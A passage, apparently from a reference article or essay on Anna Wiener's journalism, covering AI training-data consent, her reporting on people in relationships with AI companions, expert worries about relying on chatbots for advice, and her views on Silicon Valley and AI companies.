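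Spawning has called itself "the consent layer for AI", but its opt-out is also flawed in principle, because it treats silence as consent and most artists have never heard of the registry. The company's later work avoids this problem. Source.Plus helps developers assemble training data that infringes nobody's copyright, and Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* notes the release of PD12M, a collection of public-domain images. Developers can now train a model without taking anyone's work against their will. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't restrain unscrupulous developers, whom artists wanted the registry to stop.

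Wiener's profile helped Herndon's ideas reach more people. Ezra Klein said in *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, that reading the profile was one of the things that led him to interview Herndon. He had been wondering what good AI art would look like when so much of it was bad.

### A.I. companions

"Love in the Time of A.I. Companions" came out in March 2026 and is titled *Sweet Nothings* (2026) in the print magazine. It is about people who use chatbots for friendship, romance and sex, and Wiener reports mainly on these users. One recalls her reaction when her A.I. husband proposed: "Oh, that's really crazy." She thought she would be crazy to accept.

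The article begins with Adrianne Brookins, who is thirty-four and has lived all her life in San Antonio, where her family has been since the nineteenth century. She grew up in a Baptist congregation where her father played the organ. "He would open up the pipes and just make the building shake," she told Wiener. She met her husband in high school, had a son with him, worked several jobs and bought a house. In 2016 she was pregnant with a girl, the first granddaughter on either side, whom the family planned to name Desirae. Wiener introduces Brookins as a daughter, wife and mother before she mentions a chatbot.

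This partly answers Lauren Oyler's criticism of the whole genre in *My AI Boyfriend*, an essay in The Yale Review. Oyler is tired of articles that kindly ask how anyone could love a machine and then answer that people are lonely. She thinks the kindness hides a wish to put "dorks, the bereaved, and the mentally ill" on display, and that the question is dull because people have always fallen for unsuitable partners. Her essay discusses many articles and is not a review of Wiener's. Brookins does call herself an "introvert" and a "big nerd", which is close to the type Oyler has in mind. But Wiener lets her choose those words, and a woman with a husband, a son and a large family nearby does not fit the usual picture of someone with nobody to talk to.

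Most of the worry in the article comes from Amelia Miller, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who works on what she calls artificial intimacy literacy. According to the center's *Love in the Time of A.I. Companions*, she finds it "particularly concerning" that people rely on A.I. for advice, even about small things. She reasons that small requests teach people the skills they need for closer relationships. Someone who asks a colleague how to word an awkward email has to admit to not knowing, put up with an answer she may not like, and perhaps return the favor later. A person who takes every such question to a chatbot doesn't practice these skills, and may find it harder to ask for help when something serious happens.

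If Miller is right, the problem affects many people who don't have A.I. spouses, since asking a chatbot for advice is much more common than marrying one. But the argument depends on what the chatbot replaces. People lose something if they would otherwise have asked a friend, but not if they would have used a search engine or kept the question to themselves. A shy person might even rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot before having it with another person. Finding out which of these happens would take studies that follow people over time and record whom they stop asking for advice.

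Miller also works as a "human-AI relationship coach", which gives her a stake in the problem as well as a close view of it. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* introduced her to a radio audience under that description in October 2026. KQED describes chatbots as available at all hours and never asking anything of the user. This is the "frictionless" ideal that Wiener had discussed with Marx, applied to friendship. A companion that sometimes asked for a favor or was too busy to talk might be better practice for being with people, but it would probably be harder to sell.

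### Silicon Valley's beliefs and the AI companies

Wiener does not seem to have taken a public position on AI safety or on the big AI laboratories. Apart from her early review of a book on transhumanism, her fullest remarks on the industry's beliefs come from the interview with The Paris Review in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. She said that countercultural idealism had become a libertarian dislike of government and institutions, and that venture capital had then made a new kind of hubris respectable. Successful companies, she said, still thought of themselves as underdogs. She saw "a pervasive, willful reluctance in the industry to acknowledge power", and thought it was moving many people to the right.

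Only some of this applies to AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so it would be hard to accuse them of playing down what their technology might do. But Wiener's complaint was about companies, and it is easier to admit that a technology is powerful than that one's own company has too much power. She also regretted that Silicon Valley had lost its tradition of research laboratories, and wanted the industry to have closer ties to universities and government. AI companies have since revived the laboratory, but under commercial pressures she would recognize.

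Wiener still writes about work. In January 2024 she reviewed *Private Equity*, Carrie Sun's memoir of a job in high finance, and a year later she published "The Insidious Charms of the Entrepreneurial Work Ethic". Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history, reprints the magazine's summary of that essay. The summary is addressed to a passionate, purpose-driven worker and ends, "And now they've got you where they want you." Wiener's manager at the analytics firm had made the same appeal to passion and purpose when he turned down her raise.
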